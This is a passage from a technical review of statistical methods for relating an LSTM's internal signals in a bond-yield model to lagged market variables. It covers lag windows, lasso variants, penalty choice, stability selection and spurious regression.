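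How plausible this is depends on whether the network's state carries over from one six-day sequence to the next, which is unclear from the study. If it does, some weight should accumulate on lag 5. If the state resets, the window covers the unit's whole memory, but the outside variables can still cause the problem. For example, if a bond future moves two days before the yield, a unit that remembers six days of yields depends on lags 2 to 7 of the future, and lag 5 has to stand in for lags 6 and 7.

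An easy check is to lengthen the window and see whether the peak stays at lag 5, as a weekly effect would. In the example, a window of lags 0 to 12 brings the weight on lag 5 back down to 0.59 and puts 1.95 on lag 12, the new last lag. A window ending at lag 10 would be a poor choice, because a weekly rhythm might well reappear there, after two weeks, and the analyst could not tell it from the weight of the omitted lags. Nunes and colleagues report results for only one window, so their peak at lag 5 could be either a weekly effect or the weight of omitted lags.

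Checks of this kind are routine in some other fields. *lagCI enables inference of temporal causal relationships from dense multi-omic time series* looks for delays between biological measurements. It varies the longest lag tested and examines whether the best lag keeps its sign and size. It also compares the highest correlation with the second highest, because a peak only slightly higher than the next is weak evidence about timing.

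### Setting the length of the window

Researchers who regress brain recordings on speech also have to choose which lags to include. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* recommends choosing the range from what is known about the system or by comparing how well the model performs with different lags. Known delays suggest a range of about 0 to 300 milliseconds for the cortex and about 0 to 10 milliseconds for the brainstem.

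In an artificial network, the analyst can often estimate how many lags to include from the unit's recorded activity instead of relying on a rule of thumb. In an LSTM, the product of the forget gates over a span of time steps gives the fraction of the old cell state that survives, and the window should reach back until that fraction is small. This gives at least a first estimate of the window needed for the unit's own inputs, though information can also return to the cell through the hidden state. If the network's input lags behind an outside variable, the analyst should add that delay to the window.

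Comparing different windows takes more work but needs no assumption about the memory. *Econometric vs. Causal structure learning for time-series data* (2026), a study of COVID-19 data, fits a separate lasso for each maximum lag. Such comparisons should use the same days for every window, because a window of lags 0 to 20 loses 15 more days than one of lags 0 to 5, and those days could account for part of any difference in error.

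The regression's errors can also indicate whether the window is too short. In the white-noise example, the part of the signal that K lags fail to explain is aᴷh(t−K), a shrunken copy of the signal from K days earlier. Its correlation from one day to the next is a, so strongly correlated errors suggest that the window is too short. They can also mean that an important outside variable is missing, as some nearly always are.

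The number of columns grows quickly as the window of lags gets longer. With the 158 outside variables of the bond study, 21 lags make 3,318 columns, more than the 3,000 days in the study's moving window. Long lag windows also create more opportunities for false matches, especially if a variable has a regular cycle. *How processing choices effect repeatability in BOLD–CVR imaging* found an example in brain scans that measure how blood vessels respond to carbon dioxide. When the search allowed long delays, the rest periods in the stimulus could line up with the response and the stimulus periods with the baseline, so a normal response appeared with its sign reversed. The errors clustered at delays typical of each procedure, such as 60 seconds for inhaled carbon dioxide, the length of its cycle. The study's remedy is to limit the delay to the first low point in the variable's correlation with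 its own past. This rule would hardly limit the lags for a bond yield, since that correlation declines for months, but it matters for variables with a seasonal pattern.

### How the lasso chooses between neighbouring lags

Even with a window of the right length, we still have to determine which lags inside it get the weight. Daily financial series barely change from one day to the next, so neighbouring lags are almost identical. Suppose lags 0 and 1 of a standardised variable have a correlation of 0.99, their covariances with the signal are 0.70 and 0.69, and the penalty is 0.2.

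If two standardized lags have a correlation of 0.99, and their covariances with the internal signal are 0.70 for lag 0 and 0.69 for lag 1, a lasso with a penalty of 0.20 keeps only lag 0. Soft-thresholding gives lag 0 a weight of 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, which accounts for 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.495 of lag 1's covariance. The remaining 0.195 is below the penalty, so lag 1 gets a weight of zero. If the covariances are swapped, lag 1 gets 0.50 and lag 0 gets zero. A difference of 0.01 in covariance therefore determines whether the published list shows an immediate relation or a delayed one. The lasso would keep both lags only if the smaller covariance were above 0.695.

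The same thing happens on a larger scale in *Lasso-based forecast combinations for forecasting realized variances* (2016), which predicted the volatility of ten stock indices from their own past. It used an ordinary lasso and two versions that favour recent lags, the hierarchical and the ordered lasso. For London's FTSE index, the last lag with a nonzero weight was about 35 with the ordinary lasso, 6 with the hierarchical lasso and 3 with the ordered lasso. For the Euro Stoxx index, the figures were 2, 6 and 3. It seems unlikely that volatility depends on the past 35 days in London but only the past two in the euro area. The ordinary lasso can keep a single distant lag while dropping all the shorter ones, and that is enough to change the figure.

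The adaptive lasso, a popular refinement, runs an ordinary lasso and then a second one that penalises each variable in inverse proportion to the size of its weight in the first. Medeiros and Mendes, in *Adaptive LASSO estimation for ARDL models with GARCH innovations*, prove that this method finds exactly the right variables and lags as the sample grows, even with more candidates than observations. The proof requires series that return to a stable average and regressors that do not nearly duplicate each other. Daily yields and their lags may well meet neither condition. In the paper's simulations, the method picked the right set less often when the series being explained was more persistent, particularly in small samples.

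### One lag for each variable

Mahler avoided the competition between neighbouring lags by allowing only one lag per variable. This limit was built into a modified form of least angle regression, a procedure closely related to the lasso. Least angle regression starts with all weights at zero and increases the weight of the regressor that correlates most strongly with the target. When a second regressor correlates just as strongly with what remains unexplained, the procedure adjusts both weights together until a third matches their correlation, and so on.

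The result is easy to read because each variable has one delay. The rule suits monthly data such as Mahler's better than daily data, because successive months differ more and a single delay of, say, two months is plausible. With daily data, the rule still selects from nearly identical values, so in the two-lag example it would switch from lag 0 to lag 1, just as the lasso does.

The rule of keeping one lag per variable also fits poorly with how a recurrent unit works. The unit blends many past inputs. With white-noise input and a = 0.9, the best single lag explains only 19% of the signal, against 72% for six lags. A single lag also cannot represent a response to changes, since a change is the difference between two days' values. Nunes and colleagues rejected the rule because it would throw away information, citing the several lags their own regressions had kept. Their decision seems right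 for a network with memory, but the evidence they cited is weak. A lasso allowed to use several lags of a persistent variable will often do so, if only because the last lag stands in for those outside the window.

### Keeping or dropping all lags together

The group lasso, which Ming Yuan and Yi Lin introduced in 2006, makes its decision about a variable as a whole. Write w_j for the list of weights on all L lags of variable j. The penalty is then

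```
γ √L Σ_j ‖w_j‖      with  ‖w_j‖ = √( w_j0² + w_j1² + … )
```

The length ‖w_j‖ has a corner only where every weight in w_j is zero, so either all lags of the variable drop out or, in general, all stay. The factor √L adjusts for group size, which matters if some variables have more lags than others. In the two-lag example, the group lasso gives weights of 0.255 and 0.243, and swapping the covariances only swaps these two similar weights.

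This makes it the better choice for someone who mainly wants to know which variables go with a signal. The drawback is that it selects no lags at all, so the list of variables comes without any timing. The sparse group lasso is a compromise that adds an ordinary lasso penalty, with a number α between 0 and 1 to set the balance:

```
γ [ (1 − α) √L Σ_j ‖w_j‖  +  α Σ_j Σ_k |w_jk| ]
```

The sparse group lasso can drop whole variables and also single lags of the variables it keeps. However, its lasso penalty brings back some of the arbitrary choice between neighbouring lags.

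A penalty can also group weights across signals. Nicholson, Matteson and Bien (2015), in *VARX-L*, developed penalties for models in which outside variables help predict many series at once. One penalty groups each outside variable's weights at each lag across all the series, so that the variable is included at that lag for every series or for none. Applied to an LSTM, this would mean fitting all the hidden and cell states together, which would give a single list of variables and lags and remove the differences between units that come from arbitrary choices in separate regressions. Real differences between units would then appear only in the sizes of the weights, so the method is poor for testing whether units specialise.

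### Penalties that favour recent lags

Recent inputs usually matter more to a recurrent unit than old ones, and a penalty can make use of this. Nicholson, Wilms and colleagues (2020), in *High Dimensional Forecasting via Interpretable Vector Autoregression*, proposed a family of hierarchical lag penalties called HLag. They designed it for vector autoregressions, in which many series predict each other from their past values. In the most flexible version, each predictor has its own last lag. For one signal and lags 0 to 2, the penalty on a variable is

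```
γ [ ‖(w0, w1, w2)‖ + ‖(w1, w2)‖ + |w2| ]
```

The weight on lag 2 appears in all three terms of the penalty and the weight on lag 0 in only one, so older lags are penalized more heavily. If the weight on lag 1 is zero, the weight on lag 2 must be zero too. Each variable therefore keeps an unbroken run of lags starting at lag 0, and the penalty determines where the run ends. A stricter version makes all predictors of a series share the same last lag.

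The ordered lasso, described by Suo and Tibshirani (2014) in *An Ordered Lasso and Sparse Time-lagged Regression*, keeps the ordinary lasso penalty but splits each weight into a positive and a negative part, neither of which may grow from one lag to the next. The weights then usually shrink steadily as the lag increases and eventually reach zero. *Time-lagged Ordered Lasso for network inference* (2018) applies the method to networks of interacting variables and treats the lag at which a predictor's weights reach zero as the range of its influence.

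All of these rules can be tried on the two-lag example, with the same penalty of 0.2:

| Rule | Weights on lags 0 and 1 if the covariances are 0.70 and 0.69 | Weights if the covariances are 0.69 and 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso, or one lag per variable | 0.50 and 0 | 0 and 0.50 |
| Group lasso | 0.255 and 0.243 | 0.243 and 0.255 |
| Hierarchical penalty | 0.50 and 0 | 0.46 and 0.03 |
| Ordered lasso | 0.50 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

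The two weights add up to about 0.5 in every cell. The rules give about the same overall association between the variable and the signal, and differ only in how they divide it between two nearly identical columns. It is therefore much safer to report the sum of a variable's weights, keeping their signs, than the weight on any one lag.

When two lags fit almost equally well, the hierarchical penalty favours the more recent one. This is a sensible default, but it is an assumption not based on the data. If the network's input follows a variable by exactly two days, a hierarchical penalty can include lag 2 only by also including lags 0 and 1, which hides the exact two-day delay that an ordinary lasso might have found.

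Simulations suggest that assuming weights decline with lag improves accuracy when they do decline. Suo and Tibshirani generated 111 observations from four predictors with up to five lags, using true weights such as 7, 5, 4, 2 and 0. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error averaged 4.08 for the ordered lasso and 6.11 for the ordinary lasso. The ordered lasso also did better in a larger test with 20 lags, but the ordinary lasso did better when they shuffled the true weights so that they no longer declined. On daily ozone measurements from Los Angeles in 1976, both methods did better than a lasso that used no past days. The ordered lasso gave the simpler result, in which wind mattered for up to 14 days and humidity for up to 7.

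Nicholson and colleagues ran tests closer in scale to a LagLasso regression, with 45 series that predict each other and only 100 time steps. In one design, each pair of series had its own maximum lag, and the largest was four. When the methods were given four lags, the flexible version of HLag had a forecast error only 2% below the lasso's. When they were given twelve, the difference was 17%, because the lasso's forecasts had deteriorated much more. In another test, the number of lags provided was increased to as many as 50, while the true model had five. HLag's forecasts hardly worsened, but the lasso's got steadily worse.

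They also measured each method's error in finding the last lag, scaled so that keeping no lags scores 1. In the design with separate last lags, HLag scored 0.90 and the lasso 1.76, so HLag did only slightly better than keeping no lags, and the lasso did worse. The lasso often kept at least one lag near the end of the window, however long the window was. This is another reason to be careful with lag 5 in the bond yield study.

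The bond data have far more days per column than these simulations, and their series are much more persistent. The extra days should help the lasso, but persistence makes neighbouring lags nearly identical, which should hurt it. HLag's advantage is less consistent on real economic data. With 168 quarterly US indicators, the flexible version of HLag had a forecast error of 0.804, against 0.833 for the lasso. With only ten indicators, the lasso did better, at 0.875 against 0.918.

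When the window is too short, an ordered fit cannot give the last lag more weight than the earlier ones. In the earlier example with a = 0.9 and a persistent input, an ordered fit without a penalty therefore gives all six lags the same weight of 1.35. Weights that stay level up to the last lag are a sign that the window should be longer. The ordered lasso also penalizes the alternating lag weights of a unit with a negative recurrent weight more heavily than the ordinary lasso does. Weights of 1 and −0.5, for example, add up to 1.5 in the ordinary penalty but to 2.5 in the ordered one.

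### Smooth lag curves

Epidemiologists who study the delayed effects of heat or pollution rarely try to select single lags. *Distributed lag non-linear models* describes the simplest model in this field as one with a free weight for every lag, which gives imprecise estimates because the lags are so strongly correlated. The usual solution is to make the weights follow a curve. In the version that the economist Shirley Almon proposed in 1965, the curve is a polynomial in the lag k:

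```
w_k = α₀ + α₁ k + α₂ k² + …
```

A quadratic describes the whole curve with three numbers, however many lags the window has. *Assessment of Risk Hospitalization due to Acute Respiratory Incidents*, a Polish study of ozone and hospital admissions, calls the choice of degree the main difficulty of the method. The usual way to set the degree and the maximum lag is the Akaike information criterion, a score that trades off fit against the number of parameters.

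MIDAS regression, short for mixed data sampling, uses a similar idea to explain monthly or quarterly figures with daily data. Eric Ghysels and colleagues developed it in the 2000s. A common choice of curve is

```
w_k = β exp(θ₁k + θ₂k²) / Σ_m exp(θ₁m + θ₂m²)
```

The weights always have the same sign, and β is their sum. When θ₂ is zero, each weight is a fixed multiple of the one before, as in the one-unit network, and θ₁ = −0.105 corresponds to a = 0.9. Of the rules considered here, this one is closest to what a simple recurrent unit does with its input. It also makes long windows practical, so there is less reason to use a short window that shifts the effects of omitted lags onto the last one included.

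A group penalty on the lag curve's parameters can select variables, which the curve alone does not do. Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas combined polynomial lag curves with a sparse group lasso in 2022. A LagLasso analysis could do the same, using perhaps three columns for each outside variable instead of six or sixty.

A smooth curve cannot show a spike on one day. It would spread a true weekly effect at lag 5 thinly across several lags and average alternating weights to almost nothing. An analyst who suspects either pattern should first look at the weights fitted without the curve.

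More recent methods estimate the shape of the curve of lag weights from the data. *Estimating Associations Between Cumulative Exposure and Health* (2025) builds the curve from splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined smoothly, and adds a penalty on bending. It then passes the weighted sum of past exposures through a second smooth function, also estimated from the data. This structure resembles a unit that adds up its past inputs and applies tanh to the total, so it might suit internal signals that a linear regression fits badly. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) compares a neural-network approach with similar spline models. It reports that in earlier sensitivity tests, the fitted curves depended considerably on how flexible the model was in the exposure and comparatively little on the basis used for the lags.

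*Bayesian Models for Joint Selection of Features and Auto-Regressive Lags* (2025) estimates the probability that each variable and each lag belongs in the model, which shows how certain each choice is. For two nearly identical lags, a pair of middling probabilities would show the uncertainty better than weights of 0.50 and zero. However, the method selects lags of the error term, not of the outside variables. Up to five error lags were enough for the depth of the water table, and almost none were needed for the S&P 500.

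### Adding the signal's own past

The analyst can also avoid long windows by including the signal's previous value in the regression. For the one-unit network, h(t−1) and x(t) explain h(t) completely, however long the unit's memory. Economists use the same step, called the Koyck transformation, to replace an infinite series of declining lag weights with one past value of the outcome. The COVID-19 study includes each target's own history in its lasso for every maximum lag, and Medeiros and Mendes also include the target's past in their models.

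Including an internal signal's own past values in the regression changes the question it answers. A slow signal correlates so strongly with its previous value that little remains for the outside variables to explain except its day-to-day changes, and the regression may drop a variable that has tracked the signal's level for years. An analyst who wants to know which variables track a unit's level should leave out the signal's past and accept a longer window of lags. For an analyst studying what each update adds, the product of the input gate and the input node is a more direct target.

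## Choosing the penalty and checking that the selection is stable

The worked examples so far used a penalty of 0.2. Nunes and colleagues used 1.0, but going by the formula they printed, their penalty was about 1,200 times weaker because the two formulas scale the squared error differently. This difference affects how short the published lists of variables could be.

### What a penalty of 1.0 means

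The printed objective lacks the factor 1/2N, where N is the number of days, that most software, including the popular packages glmnet and scikit-learn, applies to the squared errors. Dividing the whole printed objective by 2N leaves the best weights unchanged and gives

```
(1/2N) Σ_t (error on day t)²  +  (γ/2N) Σ_j |w_j|
```

With the study's window of 3,000 days, a γ of 1.0 becomes a penalty of 1/6,000, or about 0.00017. A single regressor whose covariance with the signal is 0.5 gets a weight of 0.4998 under this penalty, compared with 0.3 under a penalty of 0.2.

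If the software had applied 1.0 in the form with 2N, every weight would have been zero, because no covariance between standardised variables exceeds 1. But the study reports many non-zero weights. In an earlier chapter of the thesis, Nunes used a γ of 4 and still kept between 5 and 25 variables for the 10-year yield. The printed formula implies a very weak penalty, but the program may have used some other scaling.

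If the inference is right, the lasso could not have filtered out much. Suppose the signal has a standard deviation of 1 and the regression's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The sample covariance between these errors and an unrelated white-noise variable then has a standard deviation of 0.1/√3000, or 0.0018. That is eleven times the penalty, so the unrelated variable would get a non-zero weight about 93% of the time. To exclude 948 unrelated columns, the penalty would have to exceed the largest of their sample covariances with the errors, which is roughly 0.1 × √(2 ln 948 / 3000) = 0.0068. This corresponds to a γ of 41 on the study's scale.

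A weak penalty would explain why the lasso apparently kept about half of the available variables. The published table is short mainly because of its threshold of 0.15, which leaves 14 variables for the hidden state.

### Ways to choose the penalty

Nunes and colleagues looked for a plateau in the number of variables and did not find one, but such a plateau can result simply from plotting the penalty on a linear axis. If every doubling of the penalty removes ten variables, the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis it drops steeply and then seems to level off.

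The range of penalties searched also matters. For the yield forecasts, Nunes tried values from 0 to 4 and chose 4 over 2 because it gave better forecasts, mainly at the longer maturities. When the best value is at the edge of the range, the search should usually go further. A natural upper limit is the smallest penalty that removes every variable, which equals the largest absolute covariance between the target and any column. If that covariance is 0.95, the limit is 5,700 on the printed scale, and a search up to 4 covers less than a thousandth of the range.

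Information criteria replace the visual judgment with a score. The two best-known ones are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

```
AIC = ln(error variance) + 2k/N
BIC = ln(error variance) + k ln(N)/N
```

For a lasso, k is the number of non-zero weights, and the analyst picks the penalty with the lowest AIC or BIC. With 3,000 days of data, an additional variable has to reduce the error variance by about 0.07% to improve the AIC and by about 0.27% to improve the BIC, so the BIC selects fewer variables.

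Cross-validation fits the lasso on some of the days and measures its error on the others. The usual version splits the days at random. Nunes rejects this for time series because it uses later data to predict earlier data. That objection matters less here, because explaining a recorded signal involves no forecast. The bigger problem is that almost every test day has neighbours in the training data with nearly the same values. A regression that has fitted accidental patterns will still do well on such days, so cross-validation will choose too weak a penalty. Holding out contiguous blocks of, say, 300 days works better, with at least five days dropped on either side so that the lag windows do not overlap.

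*An Improved Online Penalty Parameter Selection Procedure* (Nicholson and Yan, 2020) describes a stricter version called rolling validation. It splits the data into three equal periods. For each candidate penalty, it fits the lasso on all data up to a day in the middle period, predicts the next day, then moves forward one day and repeats. It selects the penalty with the lowest average squared error and measures that penalty's accuracy on the last period. With 3,000 days, 50 candidate penalties and six signals, this requires 300,000 lasso fits.

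Choosing the penalty by any form of cross-validation tends to keep too many variables, because a few useless ones with small weights do little harm to predictions. A common remedy is to use the strongest penalty whose cross-validation error is within one standard error of the lowest.

Nicholson and Yan's own method is faster because it updates the existing solution with each new observation instead of starting again. During the update, it tracks the points where a variable enters or leaves the list. It also adjusts the penalty, since the best amount of shrinkage may change over time in non-stationary data. They designed the method for autoregressions with outside variables, and it improved forecasts in simulations and on macroeconomic data. The changing penalty is a drawback for explaining a signal, because a variable can disappear from the list when the penalty rises, even if its relation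 to the signal hasn't changed.

### Accidental correlations between persistent variables

Persistent variables cause trouble for all of these methods. Two unrelated series that drift slowly will often drift together, or in opposite directions, for much of a sample. Tonini, Chiaromonte and Giovannelli (2024), in *ARMAr-LASSO*, studied this for series in which each value is φ times the previous one plus a random shock. Their analysis builds on a correction by the statistician Maurice Bartlett, which divides the number of time steps by (1 + φ²)/(1 − φ²) when both series have the same φ. The result is an effective sample size:

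| φ of both series | Effective observations in 3,000 days | Typical accidental correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 315 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 30 | 0.18 |

For a daily bond yield, φ may well be closer to 0.999. The formula that Tonini and colleagues derive is meant for at least 20 effective observations, which at 0.999 would require about 20,000 days of data. They also simulated ten unrelated series, and the largest correlation between any two was about the same with 250 time steps and a φ of 0.9 as with 50 time steps and a φ of 0.3.

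Accidental correlations matter because the lasso can reliably separate relevant from irrelevant variables only if the two groups are weakly correlated. Peng Zhao and Bin Yu showed in 2006 that it is enough for every correlation to stay below 1/(2s − 1), where s is the number of relevant variables. With ten relevant variables the limit is 0.053, and the accidental correlation in the table already exceeds it when φ is 0.9. The lasso may still succeed above the limit, but this result no longer guarantees it.

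Persistence also makes the BIC favor unrelated variables too often. With 3,000 days of data, adding an unrelated variable improves the BIC about 36% of the time if the variable and the regression's errors both have a φ of 0.9, compared with 0.5% of the time without persistence.

### Filtering the variables first

ARMAr-LASSO, the method that Tonini and colleagues propose, removes the persistence before selecting variables. Its first step fits an ARMA model to each variable, which predicts the variable from its own past values and past shocks. The second step runs the lasso on what these models failed to predict, together with past values of the target. A simple case shows why this can recover the right weights. Let the target y depend on one variable x with weight α, and let x and the error e have the same φ:

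```
y(t) = α x(t) + e(t)
x(t) = φ x(t−1) + u(t)
e(t) = φ e(t−1) + v(t)

y(t) = α u(t) + φ [ α x(t−1) + e(t−1) ] + v(t)
     = α u(t) + φ y(t−1) + v(t)
```

The weight on the shock u is the original α, and shocks do not drift. When x and e have different dynamics, the equation no longer holds exactly, but the unpenalized estimate of α is still unbiased.

The same step works for the one-unit network h(t) = a h(t−1) + b x(t). If its input follows the second equation, the signal becomes

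```
h(t) = (a + φ) h(t−1) − aφ h(t−2) + b u(t)
```

In the earlier example with a = 0.9, b = 1 and φ = 0.95, a regression on six lags put a misleading weight of 4.07 on the last lag. The filtered regression needs the input only at lag 0, with its true weight of 1.

Tonini and colleagues compared several methods in simulations with 150 candidate variables, ten of them relevant, and only 150 time steps. They used the BIC to choose the penalty for every method. The table gives the percentages of relevant and irrelevant variables that each method kept at signal-to-noise ratios of 1 and 10.

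| Method | Relevant, ratio 1 | Irrelevant, ratio 1 | Relevant, ratio 10 | Irrelevant, ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 52.0 | 18.4 | 87.0 | 14.6 |
| Lasso with the target's past | 43.8 | 6.5 | 86.5 | 13.5 |
| Lasso with the past of target and variables | 42.2 | 2.3 | 86.5 | 5.7 |
| ARMAr-LASSO | 62.4 | 2.0 | 96.6 | 2.4 |

At the lower ratio, the ordinary lasso would select about five relevant variables and 26 irrelevant ones, while ARMAr-LASSO would select six relevant and three irrelevant. When all variables also shared a common factor, as economic series tend to do, ARMAr-LASSO kept 6.2% of the irrelevant variables at the lower ratio and 8.3% at the higher one, compared with 19.7% and 16.5% for the ordinary lasso.

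They also applied the methods to 309 monthly euro-area series to forecast consumer prices a year ahead. ARMAr-LASSO selected 6 variables on average, compared with 68 for the ordinary lasso, and its forecast error was 31% lower. Its error was only 6% lower than a simple autoregression's, and that difference was not statistically significant. A competing method selected even fewer variables, 3.5 on average, but forecast much worse, so selecting few variables does not guarantee a good forecast.

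ARMAr-LASSO is most useful as a second analysis of internal signals. Because it includes the signal's own past, it selects variables whose unexpected movements coincide with those of the signal, rather than variables that track the signal's level. It assumes stationary variables, so an analyst would probably have to convert yields to daily changes first. It also does not separate near-duplicates, because the unexpected movements in a 30-year yield and a 30-year bond future are still almost the same.

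### Does the selection repeat?

A direct check on a list of variables is to produce it again from somewhat different data. Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann turned this idea into a formal method, stability selection, in 2010. The analyst runs the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the variables whose selection frequency exceeds a threshold π. If each run selects q of p columns on average, the expected number of false selections is at most

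```
q² / ( (2π − 1) p )
```

With 948 columns and a threshold of 90%, the limit is 1.2 false selections if each run keeps 30 columns, but it rises to 119 if each run keeps 300, which is too high to be useful. Stability selection therefore can't make up for a very weak penalty. The limit is also only a rough guide for daily data, because its proof assumes independent observations.

Time series require resampling in blocks. For the yield forecasts, Nunes drew 20 bootstrap samples by picking single days with replacement and putting them back in order. This was meant to measure the uncertainty of forecast errors and would be a poor way to test a selection. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the days, but 86% of those still have a neighbouring day in the sample, so the lasso is fitted to nearly the same data every time. Drawing twelve blocks of 250 days varies the data much more. The analyst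 should build the lag columns before cutting the blocks, because otherwise some lags would reach across a join into an unrelated period. A hundred or more samples are better, since a selection frequency based on 20 can easily be off by ten percentage points.

Selection frequencies for single columns can understate how stable a finding is, because the regression can select one of several similar columns in place of another. This happens with neighbouring lags, and with the long bond future, the 30-year yield and the 30-year swap rate. If each of these three appears in a third of the samples but every sample includes one of them, the stable finding is that the signal is associated with long-term interest rates. It therefore makes sense to count how often such groups are selected, as well as single variables.

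Refitting on sub-periods tests whether a relation lasts. The penalty has to be on the same scale in each period, so in the printed form a γ of 1.0 over 3,000 days corresponds to 0.5 over 1,500. In an LSTM, the list of selected variables can change even when the regression is stable, because the gates change how the unit responds to its inputs, as with the unit that fell silent at low yields. Standardising that unit's signal separately in a silent period would magnify tiny movements, which the lasso would then fit.

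Bodelet, La Vecchia and colleagues developed a formal version of this check in *Local Inference for High-dimensional Time Series* (2026). Their local lasso gives the most weight to days near a chosen date and none to distant ones, and it lets both the penalty and the set of relevant variables change over time. Repeating it for many dates shows when each variable matters. However, each fit uses a smaller sample. With a window covering a fifth of the study's 4,779 days, each fit would use about 956 days for 948 columns. Under the theory, the penalty must also be larger when the data are further from stationary.

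All of these checks use a single trained network. Retraining it from other random starting weights tests whether the signal is reproducible. The analyst has to match the units before comparing networks, because each unit's number and sign are arbitrary. Reversing the signs of the weights into a unit's input node and of all the weights applied to its hidden state flips the signal without changing the network's output. A three-unit LSTM therefore has 48 equivalent versions, from six orderings and eight combinations of signs. The analyst can match two networks simply by choosing the ordering with the highest total absolute correlation between their hidden states. In the bond study, most units follow the yield, so almost any two would correlate, and matching on daily changes would be more informative.

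Nunes and colleagues report one selection per signal, without measuring how much it would vary across resamples. This variation affects how to interpret the low overlap between units, which was 24.7% for the hidden state. The low overlap would be weak evidence of specialisation if two resamples of the same unit shared only 40% of their selected variables, and much stronger evidence if they shared 95%.

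### Confidence intervals after selection

A selection frequency does not give a confidence interval for a weight. Standard errors from an ordinary regression on the selected variables give intervals that are too narrow, because the same data were used to pick those variables for their high correlations. Lasso weights cannot simply be given standard errors either, because the penalty biases the weights towards zero and their distribution depends on which true weights are zero, which is unknown.

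One solution is the desparsified lasso, which corrects each weight for the shrinkage. For column j, a second lasso predicts x_j from all the other columns, leaving a remainder z_j. The corrected weight is

```
b_j = w_j + Σ_t z_j(t) r(t) / Σ_t z_j(t) x_j(t)
```

Here r(t) is the error of the original lasso. With a single regressor, z_j is the regressor itself. If the covariance is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.2, the lasso weight is 0.3, and the correction adds 0.2 to bring it back to 0.5. The lasso drops a variable with a covariance of 0.15, but the correction gives it an estimate of 0.15. Every variable now has a non-zero estimate with an interval around it, so the method tests relations but does not produce a short list of variables.

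*Lasso Inference for High-Dimensional Time Series* (Adamek, Smeekes and Wilms, 2020) extended this method to time series with correlated errors, even with more columns than time steps. The standard error must then use a long-run variance, which includes the covariances between z_j(t) r(t) and its past values. If this product has a φ of 0.8, the correct standard error is three times the usual one.

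The theory requires that the series depend mainly on recent shocks and that no column can be reproduced exactly from the others. The bond data may not meet the first condition, because yields may drift without a fixed average. They come close to violating the second, because the remainder z_j is tiny for a variable with near-duplicates. The intervals for such variables will be very wide, which fairly reflects how little can be learned about them from the data.

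Bodelet and colleagues relax the first condition with a desparsified version of their local lasso. It allows the weights and the variables' behaviour to change smoothly, provided that the data look nearly stationary around each date and the window is narrow enough. A yield that wanders freely fails this requirement even over short periods, so daily changes in the yield would again be the safer choice. Tonini and colleagues leave a desparsified ARMAr-LASSO to future work.

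The intervals also need to be corrected for the number of tests. Six signals and 948 columns give 5,688 intervals, and at the 95% level about 284 of them would exclude zero even if no variable were related to any signal. Under the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, a weight must be about 4.4 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. Testing whole groups of variables, chosen in advance, reduces the number of tests. Another option is to select variables in one half of the data and estimate their weights in the other, with a gap between the halves. This avoids using the same days twice, but it leaves fewer days for each step and assumes that the relations are the same in both halves.

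## Testing whether the fit could arise by chance

Selection frequencies and confidence intervals describe individual variables. One can also test the regression as a whole by checking whether it fits better than it would with variables unrelated to the network. Nunes and colleagues ran one such test.

### The comparison with random numbers

Nunes and colleagues replaced the market and economic variables with the same number of Gaussian random variables, applied LagLasso to the network's signals again and calculated the mean squared error. They did this one hundred times and concluded, with statistical significance, that the error with the real variables could not belong to the same distribution as the errors with random variables. Nunes adds that the error with the real variables was two orders of magnitude smaller than the average error across the hundred runs.

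The test rules out the explanation that a regression with so many columns would fit anything. Ordinary least squares fitted to 948 columns of noise over 3,000 days would explain about 32% of the signal's variance by accident, or about 1/3,000 per column. Because the study standardised its signals, this corresponds to an error of 0.68. The real variables gave an error two orders of magnitude smaller, or about 0.007, so they explained roughly 99% of the variance. Neither publication specifies whether the errors come from the days used for fitting. If they come from new days, the noise regression would have an error of about 1.46, and the real variables would still explain more than 98% of the variance.

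Nunes's thesis describes the random variables as orthogonal vectors that span the same space as the market data. This can't be right, because least squares would then give identical fits with both sets. The random variables span a random part of the space of all possible signals. The market variables span a different part, which contains many slowly drifting curves like the signal.

A low error against white noise therefore shows only that the market variables together can reproduce the shape of the signal. Unrelated variables that drift slowly might do this as well, so the low error does not show that the selected variables are the right ones.

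### Spurious regression

Economists call an accidental fit between drifting series a spurious regression. Granger and Newbold (1974) demonstrated it in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* with random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. They generated series of 50 values, regressed one random walk on up to five unrelated ones, and applied the usual significance test at the 5% level. They also repeated the regressions on the changes from one step to the next. Each row of the table summarises 100 simulations. The corrected R² is the share of variance explained, adjusted for the number of regressors.

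| Unrelated random walks in the regression | False positives, levels | Average corrected R², levels | False positives, changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 8% |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 2% |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 6% |

With a single regressor, a weight must be about 11.2 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of the usual 2. A longer sample does not help. *Spurious Regression* (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2009) describes a proof by the econometrician Peter Phillips that the test statistic grows with the square root of the sample size, so a large enough sample makes a false positive certain.

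The reason becomes clearer if we split a random walk into waves. Subtract its mean, and let wave k be a cosine that completes k half-cycles over the sample. On average, wave k then carries the following share of the variance:

```
share of wave k = 6 / (π² k²)
```

The slowest wave accounts for 61% of a random walk's variance on average, the next for 15% and the third for 7%. The ten slowest together account for 94%. Every random walk therefore consists mostly of the same few slow waves in different proportions, so a regression can fit one by combining several unrelated others. White noise spreads its variance equally across all the waves, about 0.03% each over 3,000 days, so a regression would need a huge number of white-noise columns to fit another white-noise series.

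*New Tools for Understanding Spurious Regressions* (Phillips, 1998) shows that a regression on enough independent random walks can fit another, unrelated random walk as closely as desired.

A rough calculation from the wave shares suggests that 158 independent random walks would leave between 1% and 2% of another random walk unexplained over 3,000 days. Using six lags of each would reduce this to about 1%, because the extra columns act much like noise and fit another quarter of what is left. This is close to the error implied for the real market variables, so unrelated random walks might have produced about the same gap of two orders of magnitude.

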